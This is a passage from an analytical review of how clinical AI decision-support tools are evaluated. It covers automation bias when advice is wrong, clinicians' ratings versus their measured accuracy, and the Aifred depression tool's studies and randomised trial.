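Both studies measured what physicians did when the advice was wrong, so they provide information about safety that an opinion survey cannot. To estimate the danger to patients, a hospital would also need to know how often the tool gives wrong advice. The Imperial researchers set that rate themselves, at one recommendation in three.

The table shows why the rate matters. It gives the expected results for every 1,000 recommendations if physicians stop 83% of unsafe ones and 29% of safe ones, as they did at Imperial.

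| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Unsafe recommendations that go ahead | Safe recommendations that physicians stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 290 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 287 |
| 10% | 17 | 261 |

The number of dangerous recommendations that go ahead varies a hundredfold, although the physicians are equally good at spotting them in every row. In practice, their behaviour would probably also change with the error rate, because physicians who have seen hundreds of consecutive acceptable recommendations may stop checking carefully. A session with two errors in six cases cannot test this. A simulation with realistically rare errors would need far more cases, as the arithmetic for Aifred's consultations showed.

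Medical records are a better source for error rates. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used them to examine the AI Clinician, an experimental tool that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. They defined four hazardous decisions, including giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure, and giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressor and little or no fluid. They looked for these decisions at 984,269 points in the records of intensive care patients. The AI Clinician chose one of them at 20,079 points (2.0%), and the clinicians who had treated the patients did so at 21,489 (2.2%). After the researchers retrained the tool with penalties for hazardous decisions, it chose one at 18,929 points (1.9%).

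A simulation with six mannequin patients could not have produced such figures, but the figures have weaknesses too. The count includes only the four kinds of error the researchers defined, and experts disagree about exactly when blood pressure becomes too low or too high. The records may also omit good reasons for some of the clinicians' decisions. The researchers counted the tool's errors in the same records they had used to train it, and it might do worse with patients from another hospital.

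A tool's error rate also depends on which patients it is used for. Sivaraman and colleagues compared their sepsis model's recommendations with clinicians' actual decisions in the records of 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. The model's recommendations had better estimated results overall, but not among patients with abnormal measurements in many parts of the body. Physicians are especially likely to want help with such patients. In the Spanish study, the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%), counting both displayed and hidden suggestions. But that rate applies to 40 unusually hard cases and to GPT-4o, which newer models have long outperformed.

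A hospital could get a more relevant estimate by running a tool in the background with its own patients, as the Spanish team did in the unassisted consultations, and checking the output later. This works fairly well for diagnoses, since the correct one often becomes clear with time. Treatment recommendations are harder to check because each patient receives only one treatment.

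## Written-case experiments that compare rated usefulness with accuracy

Researchers can send written cases over the internet to far more clinicians than a simulation centre could easily test. If they record each clinician's decision on a case and ask the same clinician how useful the AI tool's advice was, they can check whether clinicians give higher ratings to the advice that helps them more.

### Choosing an antidepressant with right and wrong advice

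In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) studied the decision that Aifred is meant to support. Mainly through social media, they recruited 220 US clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, 195 of whom worked in psychiatry. Each clinician worked through 17 cases based on five invented patients, whose names and ages changed between cases. Every patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a medical problem that made some other antidepressants a poor choice.

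Clinicians saw no advice in five cases. In the other 12, they saw five antidepressants supposedly ranked by a machine-learning model, with the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each drug for at least three months. The researchers had made up the model's output. The top-ranked drug was one of the best choices in eight cases and a poor choice in four. One poor choice was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, for whom guidelines favour other drugs.

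The researchers also varied the explanation. Some lists had none, and some had a placebo, a sentence about diagnostic codes that explained nothing. Others had four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model, much like Aifred's list of influential variables. The rest had prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who sleeps badly.

Five psychopharmacologists (specialists in psychiatric drugs) rated 24 antidepressants for each patient to provide a reference answer. They scored a best choice 1, a fair choice 0.5 and a worst choice 0, and each drug's final score was the one they gave it most often. After choosing a drug, clinicians rated how much the recommendation had helped them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal").

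| Advice | Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Average usefulness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | not applicable |
| Correct, all cases | 0.384 | 3.52 |
| Correct, no explanation | 0.394 | 3.45 |
| Correct, with patient facts | 0.397 | 3.54 |
| Wrong, all cases | 0.299 | 3.40 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 0.298 | 3.38 |
| Wrong, with placebo | 0.311 | 3.36 |
| Wrong, with patient facts | 0.262 | 3.48 |
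| Wrong, with rules of thumb | 0.327 | 3.36 |

Clinicians were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with none, but not significantly more accurate with correct advice. Across all 12 cases with advice, they averaged 0.356, almost the same as without advice. They would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the top recommended drug. When the advice was correct, that drug was worth a full point, so their average of 0.384 in those cases means they chose it at most 38% of the time.

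Clinicians rated correct advice only 0.12 of a point more useful than wrong advice. Researchers comparing two separate groups of physicians would need about 1,300 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Wrong advice still averaged 3.40, above the middle of the scale, so a developer whose tool gave only bad advice might have read its ratings as mild approval. Clinicians' confidence in their decisions was no better at revealing bad advice, since it hardly differed between no advice (3.67 out of 5), correct advice (3.65) and wrong advice (3.62).

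Clinicians were least accurate when wrong advice came with facts about the patient, yet they rated this advice slightly higher than correct advice with no explanation. The differences in ratings between types of explanation could be due to chance. The accuracy results do not establish that patient facts did more harm than the other explanations, because accuracy with wrong advice and patient facts was significantly lower only when compared with having no advice. But a developer who chose among the explanations by their ratings would have had no reason to avoid patient facts.

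Clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the advice as more useful (correlation 0.32) but to choose less accurately (−0.19). Those who were "extremely familiar" chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. The most familiar clinicians would have seemed the most promising users if the study had collected only ratings.

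This result needs some caution because people who tend to tick high numbers would report high familiarity and usefulness whatever they thought of the advice. A clinician picking at random from 24 drugs would also match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so some of the "extremely familiar" participants may have been clicking through the survey for the $20 gift card.

### What the antidepressant experiment leaves open

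The accuracy scores measure agreement with five experts, all from the northeastern United States, not whether patients recovered. Several antidepressants may suit the same patient, so a clinician who scored 0.5 may have chosen as well as one who scored 1. The experts are probably more reliable about which drugs to avoid, because a medical reason against a drug is easier to agree on than a single best choice. The evidence that wrong advice did harm is therefore somewhat more convincing than the evidence that correct advice did not help.

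As in a simulation centre, a careless answer could not harm a patient. These clinicians also could not ask the patient another question, which physicians can do when an actor plays the patient.

Jacobs and colleagues also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, to stop clinicians forming the general view of accuracy that they might develop after months with one tool. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gave participants more opportunity to learn how far to trust the AI. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and found out after every case whether the AI had been right.

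The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. The average acceptance rate over the whole session was no lower, so there is little sign that feedback helped, although later errors may have been harder to spot. Such feedback can teach people that a tool is often wrong without teaching them to recognise the next error. Physicians might have done better than this group, since most nurses do not routinely make diagnoses on their own.

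Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, even though they were free to ignore the advice and use ordinary references.

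Like the Imperial researchers, Jacobs and colleagues wrote the advice themselves and made a third of it wrong, so their results cannot show how often a current model errs. A better model would give bad advice less often, but clinicians would not necessarily become better at noticing the bad advice that remained or reporting it in a questionnaire.

### Low ratings and strong influence in intensive care

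Doctors can also be influenced by a tool they do not rate highly. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the Imperial College group had 86 intensive care doctors choose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. The cases came from real hospital records and the advice from a real model, the AI Clinician.

After four practice cases, each doctor completed 12 more, divided among four conditions. In one, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the others, they also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the five patient features that had contributed most to the model's assessment. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far the extra information shifted the doses doctors chose.

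The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one. Vasopressor doses shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Information about other doctors' doses had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

The AI's advice clearly affected what the doctors prescribed, although their low ratings alone might have suggested that they would disregard it. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors still in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. The two groups' average ratings for how likely they were to use an AI system for sepsis prescriptions were 2.55 and 2.16, respectively.

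Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. The researchers therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations. This result is firmer evidence than the group's later eye-tracking comparison with 19 physicians, because a sample of 86 doctors with one rating each has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3.

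The study is still limited because the explanations had no detectable influence beyond that of the AI's doses, which left the ratings with little to predict. The researchers also measured how close each doctor's dose was to the AI's, but some doctors would have chosen a similar dose without advice, so closeness alone doesn't show that the AI influenced them. There was also no reference answer, so nobody can tell whether the doctors who moved towards the AI's dose treated the patient better or worse.

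### Ratings of advice from language models

More recent experiments have used real language model output, including its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans, from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

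Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains of 5.0 points with a single diagnosis and 2.5 with a ranked list could have been due to chance. Radiologists with the ranked list were also the most likely to follow GPT-4 when it was wrong. They gave its incorrect first suggestion as their own diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists did this 25% to 31% of the time with a single diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. Yet the three groups found the AI about equally helpful.

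The format may not have caused all of these differences, because GPT-4 also gave better answers when asked to reason step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with that format, compared with 15 for the single diagnosis and 13 for the first item on the ranked list. When the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. The radiologists' ratings did not reflect the benefit they got from step-by-step reasoning, whether it came from the format or from better diagnoses.

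One reason may be that each radiologist saw only one format and had nothing to compare it with. The physicians who tried Aifred likewise had nothing to compare it with. The groups of 23 to 30 radiologists were also too small to detect anything but a large difference in ratings.

Physicians' ratings of an AI tool can be informative and still be unreliable when an error is most dangerous. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and displays the textbook and guideline passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

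The physicians rated the evidence for an answer rather than its usefulness, and their ratings were generally a good guide to whether the answer was right. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found at least one supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. But in 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for CORA's, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought a passage supported it.

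These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad passages at random. Physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in the text. The overall gain in accuracy is also hard to attribute to CORA alone, because everyone answered twice and some might have corrected themselves anyway.

Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of the common opinion that a language model is reasonably safe as long as physicians keep final responsibility for the decision. Physicians agreed with that opinion in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*. CORA's users also had the final decision, and they gave up a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases.

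### When ratings and performance agree

An experiment with ultrasound images suggests the opposite. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from images of its head. They judged 65 images unaided, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation, which compared parts of the image with images from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation added, but the second drop was not statistically significant.

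Some participants did better with explanations and others did worse. Those who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between the helpfulness rating and the change in error. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this to mean that participants knew when explanations were helping them, and contrast it with the findings from intensive care.

With ten people, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be weak. The researchers also tested many other characteristics, which makes a coincidental result more likely. Even a strong correlation would show only which users benefited more than others, while a hospital also needs to know whether users benefit on average. The same participants' opinions were misleading on that question. The model's estimates cut the participants' error by a third, but their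 agreement that they would be comfortable using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study.

Opinions may follow quality more closely when clinicians can recognise errors themselves. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed 40 patients with lung problems, with help from a conversational AI that made few errors in some sets of cases and more in others. They rated their trust at 4.66 out of 5 when the AI was more reliable and 2.72 when it was less reliable. But they chose the right diagnosis from three options at least 95% of the time in both conditions. They probably noticed many of the AI's errors because they could have solved most of the cases without it.

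Trust was a much poorer guide to the best way of presenting an explanation. The general practitioners gave explanations in highlighted text an average trust rating of 4.17 and those in tables 3.02, but they were about equally accurate with both (96.4% with highlighted text and 96.8% with tables). Some who preferred highlighted text said they knew this format best from other AI products. Accuracy was so close to 100% that the experiment could not have detected much difference between the formats.

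Physicians may also find it harder to distinguish good tools from very good ones. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians' ratings of language models' capabilities rose with the models' scores on medical tests, but the increases got smaller at higher scores.

Clinicians who cannot solve a case themselves may judge advice partly by whether it agrees with them. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* evaluates software that helps identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Participants found its support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed. A tool that agrees with a physician's diagnosis can reassure the physician without changing the decision, and it may seem just as useful when the diagnosis is wrong.

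## The same depression tool in clinics and in a randomised trial

After the simulation sessions, Aifred's developers tested the tool with real patients, first in a small clinic study and then in a randomised trial. Physicians used the tool for weeks or months instead of an afternoon, and they treated patients whose depression could improve or persist.

### Fourteen patients in Quebec clinics

*Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes a study in which four general practitioners and three psychiatrists in Quebec used Aifred with their own patients between January and November 2020. The researchers had hoped for ten physicians and 30 to 40 patients, but the pandemic prevented three other psychiatrists from recruiting anyone. Seventeen patients consented and 14 completed the study, which meant attending one appointment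 without the tool and at least two with it. Most of these appointments took place by phone or video.

The main outcome was appointment length, because physicians had told the developers that longer appointments would discourage them from using the tool. Most physicians in the simulation had been willing to spend up to five minutes on it, which provides a benchmark. Among the 13 patients with usable data, appointments averaged 19.5 minutes without the tool, then 17.7 and 21.5 minutes at the two visits with it. The average across those two visits was almost exactly the same as without the tool. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about five minutes shorter to five minutes longer, so an average increase of well over five minutes is unlikely. *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*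 states that the sample was too small to detect modest changes.

This was new information, because the researchers had fixed the length of the simulated consultations at ten minutes. New software faults also appeared in the clinics. At one visit the guideline module compared questionnaire scores incorrectly, and at two others a link between its pages was broken. The simulated patients had come only once, so the developers had little chance in those sessions to find mistakes in how the tool follows a patient over time.

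In *A mixed-methods feasibility study* (Qassim, Golden and colleagues, 2023), six of the seven physicians found the AI model useful in making treatment decisions, compared with 12 of 20 in the simulation. The confidence interval for six out of seven runs from 49% to 97%, so the difference is not evidence that physicians found the model more useful with real patients. Five of the seven trusted the tool and five expected to keep using it, but only four said they would use the AI model in future, and the other three were unsure.

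The high rating for treatment decisions is surprising, because physicians had already made many of those decisions before they opened the tool. To compare appointment lengths, the researchers introduced it only after the first appointment, when many patients already had a prescription. One psychiatrist said they had not used the AI much in practice. The interviews suggest that physicians may have valued the tool for reassurance, which it can provide without changing what they prescribe. Five said it had confirmed their decisions, and five trusted it because its suggestions matched their own opinions. Four said they had become more open to drugs they would not otherwise have considered, but without a comparison group the study could not show whether their prescriptions changed.

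Some comments repeated those from the simulation. Three physicians had about an hour of training but would have felt more comfortable with more practice. A psychiatrist paid little attention to small differences between the percentages, reasoning that five points could matter across a population but not for one patient. A criticism more specific to real practice came from a psychiatrist with complex patients, who hesitated to trust the AI fully because it took no account of treatments that had already failed. Qassim and colleagues replied that the data and the model's design did not allow for this, and that later versions should.

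Real patients also gave their views for the first time. Eight of 13 felt that the tool had improved their care, and the other five noticed no effect. Six thought it had improved their relationship with their physician, and seven saw no change. This is encouraging, given that nearly half of the physicians in the simulation had found the consultation less personal or the tool intrusive. However, these patients already knew their physicians. Patient and physician also could not look at the screen together in phone appointments, so the study could not test the actors' advice that physicians turn the screen towards the patient. Few patients worried about how the AI worked, and one said it didn't matter as long as it did work.

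### A different model for the trial

The developers took a newer neural network into the trial than the one physicians had used in the simulation. *Development and Validation of a Deep-Learning Model for Differential Treatment Benefit Prediction* (Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) describes the newer network. The developers started with 57 studies of depression treatment and kept 22 (21 according to the trial article), conducted between 1991 and 2016. These supplied data on 9,042 patients with at least moderate depression, nearly twice as many as for the earlier network. The new network used 25 clinical and demographic variables and gave remission probabilities for ten treatments: eight single drugs and two combinations.

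The developers trained the network on 80% of the patients, refined it on another 10% and ran a final test on the remaining 10%, about 900 people. Its area under the curve in that test was 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Development of the treatment prediction model*, the peer-reviewed version, reports the same score. An earlier network by the team, which covered only four treatments, had scored 0.69. A related six-drug model from the same team, trained on data from 5,032 patients, scored 0.7 according to *Development of a differential treatment selection model for depression*. The three networks were tested on different data, so the scores do not prove that the newest was worse, but adding patients and treatments had not made it clearly more accurate.

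The new network usually ranked escitalopram first, which Benrimoh, Armstrong and colleagues say is consistent with its training data. Its rankings of the other treatments varied more from patient to patient. Ranking escitalopram first is sensible if the drug is slightly better for most people. But a physician could follow much of the network's advice by trying escitalopram first for everyone, so a test of personalised prediction should compare the network with that rule.

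*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an independent review, found 19 studies of machine learning that could help compare antidepressants. Aifred's was the only one in which a single model ranked several treatments for the same patient, which is what a prescriber needs. The review also cites the developers' estimate, from a simulation on stored data, that remission would rise from about 43% to 54% if patients received the model's preferred treatment instead of a random one. Seven of the 19 studies tested their models on independent data, but Aifred's did not. Its 900 test patients came from the same studies as the training patients.

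As with the earlier network, a good score for predicting who will recover does not show that the model can pick the better drug. A hypothetical patient with mild symptoms and a job might do well on all ten treatments, and a model could score well above 0.5 just by identifying such patients. He and colleagues found that most of the studies did not formally separate predicting who will recover from predicting which drug will work better.

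### How the trial worked

*Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, by Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, reports the trial, which ran at nine sites in Canada and the United States. It was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned clinicians instead of individual patients. Twenty-five clinicians received the tool and 22 formed the control group. Patients were in the same group as their clinician.

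The control group received more than usual care. Its clinicians attended a presentation on the Canadian guidelines, received a copy of them and got their patients' questionnaire results as PDF files. Clinicians in the tool group had the same guideline training, and Aifred Health's David Benrimoh trained both groups. Patients in both groups could fill in questionnaires and follow their symptoms online. The main difference was therefore that the tool matched scores to guideline advice and calculated remission probabilities for one group of clinicians. These clinicians could ignore its output and only had to log in at each visit. The researchers reminded those who did not log in.

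Patients had five visits over 12 weeks. Raters interviewed them and scored their depression on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 60. Patients needed a score of at least 20 to enter the trial, and a final score below 11 counted as remission. The raters did not know which group a patient was in, an important safeguard because scoring depression involves judgement. Patients knew that there were two groups but not how they differed. The clinicians inevitably knew whether they had the tool, but the researchers did not tell them which outcomes the trial would measure.

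Recruiting patients for the trial was much harder than the developers had expected. In the clinic study, they had concluded that recruitment should not be a barrier, partly because an unpublished project had enrolled 34 patients in seven months. But 20 of the trial's 47 clinicians recruited nobody. After 17 months the researchers had 74 eligible patients, and they stopped early because they had run out of money, which they attribute to pandemic delays. They analysed the 61 patients who had at least two depression scores.

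### Twelve remissions against none

Twelve of the 42 patients in the tool group (28.6%) reached remission, compared with none of the 19 in the control group. The researchers compared the groups using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Given 12 remissions in total, the test calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly if the tool had no effect.

The chance that all 12 fall among the 42 patients in the tool group is

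42/61 × 41/60 × 40/59 × … × 31/50 = 0.006

The test then adds the chance of divisions in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely, which is also about 0.006. The total is P = 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is evidence against the groups having had the same chance of remission. But repeating the calculation with one or two remissions in the control group shows that the result depends heavily on there having been none.

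| Control patients in remission | Control remission rate | P value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 19 (observed) | 0% | 0.012 |
| 1 of 19 | 5% | 0.047 |
| 2 of 19 | 11% | 0.19 |

Two remissions is about what Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected in their control group. They cite two earlier studies of similar patients, with remission rates of about 10% and 11%, and say that a rate of 10% would have meant 1.9 remissions. They argue that having none isn't surprising in so small a group, and they are right, because with a true rate of 10%, a group of 19 would have no remissions about one time in seven. But a control group that did worse than expected also means that the trial probably overstates the benefit. With the expected number of remissions in that group, the main finding would have been well short of statistical significance.

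The researchers expect a larger trial to find a difference in remission rates of roughly 20 percentage points, close to the effect they had planned for. Their expectation assumes that chance lowered the control group's rate but did not raise the tool group's, which also came from a small sample. By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the observed difference is about 8 to 44 points. A trial would need about 62 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between remission rates of 30% and 10%, before allowing for dropouts.

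The calculation also treats the 61 patients as independent, although the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The 12 remissions would be weaker evidence for the tool if several occurred among one skilled psychiatrist's patients than if they were spread across many practices. Correcting for this would probably make only a modest difference, because the clinicians who recruited anyone averaged only two or three patients each.

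The result changes little if dropouts are counted as not having recovered. The tool group lost 11 of its 53 patients before a second score, and the control group lost two of 21. Counting all 13 this way, 12 of 53 patients recovered in the tool group and none of 21 in the control group, and P rises only to about 0.015.

The other measures also favoured the tool. Depression scores fell by an average of 12.0 points in the tool group and 4.9 in the control group (P = 0.05), a gap larger than the minimum the researchers consider clinically important. Scores at least halved in 17 of 42 patients with the tool and three of 19 without it (P = 0.06). Patients improved by 1.26 points a week with the tool and 0.37 without it (P = 0.03). These results make it less likely that the remission finding is due only to the choice of 11 points as the cut-off, but they are not independent confirmation because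 they are all calculated from the same set of scores.

### Unequal groups and a combined treatment

The tool group recruited two and a half times as many patients as the control group. More of its clinicians recruited at least one patient (16 against 11), and those who did recruited more patients on average. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence in Depression* reports that clinicians in both groups had spent about ten months in the study, so a longer recruitment period cannot explain the gap.

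Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that clinicians who had the tool were keen to use it. They acknowledge that this enthusiasm might have led them to treat their patients with more care, which could improve outcomes whatever the software displayed. But they note that patients did not know which group they were in. This reduces the influence of patients' expectations but does not affect the clinicians' enthusiasm or which patients they invited. Clinicians knew their group before they invited anyone, and those with the tool may have approached people they thought it could help.

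The groups did not differ clearly in the characteristics measured at the start, but with only 19 control patients, sizeable differences could arise by chance. The tool group began with slightly more severe depression, a lower employment rate and more post-traumatic stress disorder, while the control group had more alcohol use disorder. These differences do not all favour one group, so they do not explain the result, though they could still have distorted it somewhat.

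Even if the benefit is real, the trial can't show what produced it. The tool group had guideline advice tailored to each visit, AI predictions and regular prompts to log in. Any of these could have led a clinician to raise a dose sooner or change a drug that was not working. Benrimoh and colleagues call for research to separate the components. The most direct way would have been to add a third group with the guideline module but no AI, though it would have been hard to fill because recruiting for two groups was already difficult.

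There are reasons to doubt that the AI's predictions caused most of the difference in outcomes between the two groups. Clinicians opened the predictions at 67% of first visits and 7% of second visits, so perhaps a quarter of patients had a clinician who never looked at them. The developers intended the predictions only for the start of treatment, so little later use was expected. Three quarters of the patients had recurrent depression, and many had probably taken antidepressants before, yet the model still could not take failed treatments into account. The trial article does not compare the drugs prescribed in the two groups, which would have helped to show whether the predictions changed clinicians' choices.

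The trial is also far too small to check whether the predictions were accurate. About 43% of the patients in the training data had reached remission, compared with 20% of those in the trial. If the percentages on the screen averaged close to 43%, they were probably too high for the trial patients, many of whom had other psychiatric disorders. A model can overestimate every patient's chances and still rank the drugs correctly, but a physician who tells a patient that they have a 45% chance of recovering on a drug also needs that percentage to be accurate.

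### Which simulation findings held up

The table sets the main findings from the three studies side by side.

| Question | Simulation centre | Clinic study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did clinicians value or consult the AI model? | 12 of 20 found it useful for treatment decisions | 6 of 7 found it useful for treatment decisions | They opened its results at 67% of first visits |
| Did they keep using the tool? | 17 or 18 of 20 expected to use it for at least some patients | All 7 logged in for both visits with the tool | Log-ins fell from 88% of first visits to 56% of fifth visits |
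| Did it affect the length of appointments? | 8 of 20 expected to save time | No clear change among 13 patients | Not a main outcome |
| Did family physicians benefit most? | They rated it more useful than psychiatrists did | 4 of 7 physicians were general practitioners | None took part |
| Did more patients recover? | The patients were actors | The study was not designed to show this | 12 of 42 with the tool, 0 of 19 without |

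The simulation gave a reasonable early indication that physicians could fit the tool into an appointment, and this finding held up best. Physicians fitted it into ten-minute consultations with actors, the clinic study found no large increase in appointment length, and most clinicians in the trial used the tool at most visits.

The simulation was a poorer guide to continued use. Nearly all the physicians in it could see themselves using Aifred for some patients, and in the clinic study every physician logged in for every patient. In the trial, log-ins fell steadily from visit to visit, despite the reminders. Use of the guideline module, which the developers meant for the whole course of treatment, reached 80% at the second visit and dropped to 47% at the fifth. Part of the decline may have been reasonable, since a clinician whose patient is recovering needs less advice. But the decline also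 fits the concern that interest in a new tool wears off. A simulation session with three actors in one afternoon could not have shown this.

None of the trial's evidence that the tool helps patients came from family physicians, the group that Tanguay-Sela and colleagues had singled out as finding it most useful. The trial therefore could not test the suggestion that family physicians benefit most. All 50 clinicians originally recruited worked in psychiatry: 39 psychiatrists, nine residents and two nurse practitioners, according to the preprint. The researchers had planned to include primary care but found recruitment there too difficult during the pandemic.

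The benefit in primary care could be larger or smaller. Family physicians may know the guidelines less well and so gain more from the tool. But their patients often have less complicated depression, and more of them may recover without the tool. Large trials in this setting are possible. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports on PETRUSHKA, a different online tool for choosing antidepressants, which researchers tested against usual prescribing in 520 adults at 47 sites. Fewer patients stopped treatment when their clinicians used it. These results do not apply to Aifred, but a trial of similar size could establish how much Aifred helps in primary care.

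None of the later studies checked whether physicians who rated the tool highly got better results with it. The simulation, the clinic study and the trial reported on different groups of clinicians, and the AI model changed during that time. The trial's result, favourable or not, therefore cannot prove whether the 12 physicians in the simulation were right about the model they saw.

### From "useful" to "likely safe"

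Each article about Aifred cites the ones before it, and the later articles describe the early evidence more confidently. Tanguay-Sela and colleagues called their simulation findings preliminary. Qassim and colleagues write that the simulation had shown the tool to be easy to use and that physicians had perceived it as useful and trustworthy, which is still a fair summary. In the trial article, Benrimoh and colleagues write that testing "in vivo" (in real life) had demonstrated that the platform was "feasible, easy to use, and likely safe".

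They cite four papers for this, two on the 20 physicians who treated actors and two on the seven physicians and 14 patients in Quebec. "Feasible" and "easy to use" reasonably describe what these studies found, but "likely safe" does not, because no actor took a drug and the clinic study was tiny. None of its 14 patients had a serious adverse event related to the tool, but by the formula used earlier for the simulated consultations, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

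The tool's design gave better reasons than the physicians' opinions to expect little harm. The tool listed drugs that guidelines already recommended, gave standard doses and left every decision to a clinician who would see the patient again within weeks. These features made it reasonable to proceed to a supervised trial, and would have done so even if the physicians in the simulation had disliked the tool.

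The trial provides somewhat more evidence on safety. Clinicians reported 1.9 adverse events per patient with the tool and 2.7 without it. Three patients had serious events, all in the tool group. According to the preprint, these were two emergency visits and a brief hospital stay, each involving suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and all three patients recovered. The lead investigator at each patient's site judged that the tool had not caused the event. The tool group included 48 of the 67 patients in the safety analysis, so chance alone would put all three events in that group about 36% of the time, and their distribution is not evidence of harm. But even if the tool harmed none of the 48 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 6%.

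### The company and product since the trial

Aifred Health (2024) announced in January that it had concluded the trial and was preparing applications to regulators in Canada and the United States. It said it was fully funded until the approvals it expected, but did not mention that the trial had stopped early for lack of money. The company may have had enough money for the applications but not for the rest of the trial, since applying costs much less than recruiting hundreds more patients. Still, anyone who read only the press release would have thought the trial had finished as planned.

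In September, Aifred Health (2024) announced that Health Canada had licensed the tool for sale as a medical device for moderate to severe depression. The company said the trial had shown a significant improvement in remission, but did not give the number of patients. It attributed better responses to the personalised choice of drugs, although the trial did not isolate the effect of that choice. It also listed family doctors first among the clinicians it had developed the tool for.

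The peer-reviewed trial article appeared in August 2025, almost a year after the licence. In it, Benrimoh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask independent investigators to repeat the trial with more patients, a more cautious position than in the company's announcements. It is unclear how widely clinicians now use Aifred. The company was still preparing its US application in September 2024. BDC, a Canadian development bank that invested in the company in 2020, lists it on an undated page among the "legacy investments" of a seed fund, but this does not show whether the product is on sale.

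## Clinicians' opinions and measured effects of tools in everyday use

A tool in everyday use records what clinicians do with it, as Aifred did in the AID-ME trial. Researchers can compare those records, and the results for patients, with what clinicians think of the tool. Four examples, chosen because researchers had studied both opinions and effects, can show how a tool's users come to be right or wrong about it, but not how closely opinions and effects agree in general.

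### An assistant that clinicians had to ask

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Clinical officers could click a button during a visit to have a large language model comment on the notes, diagnosis or treatment plan.

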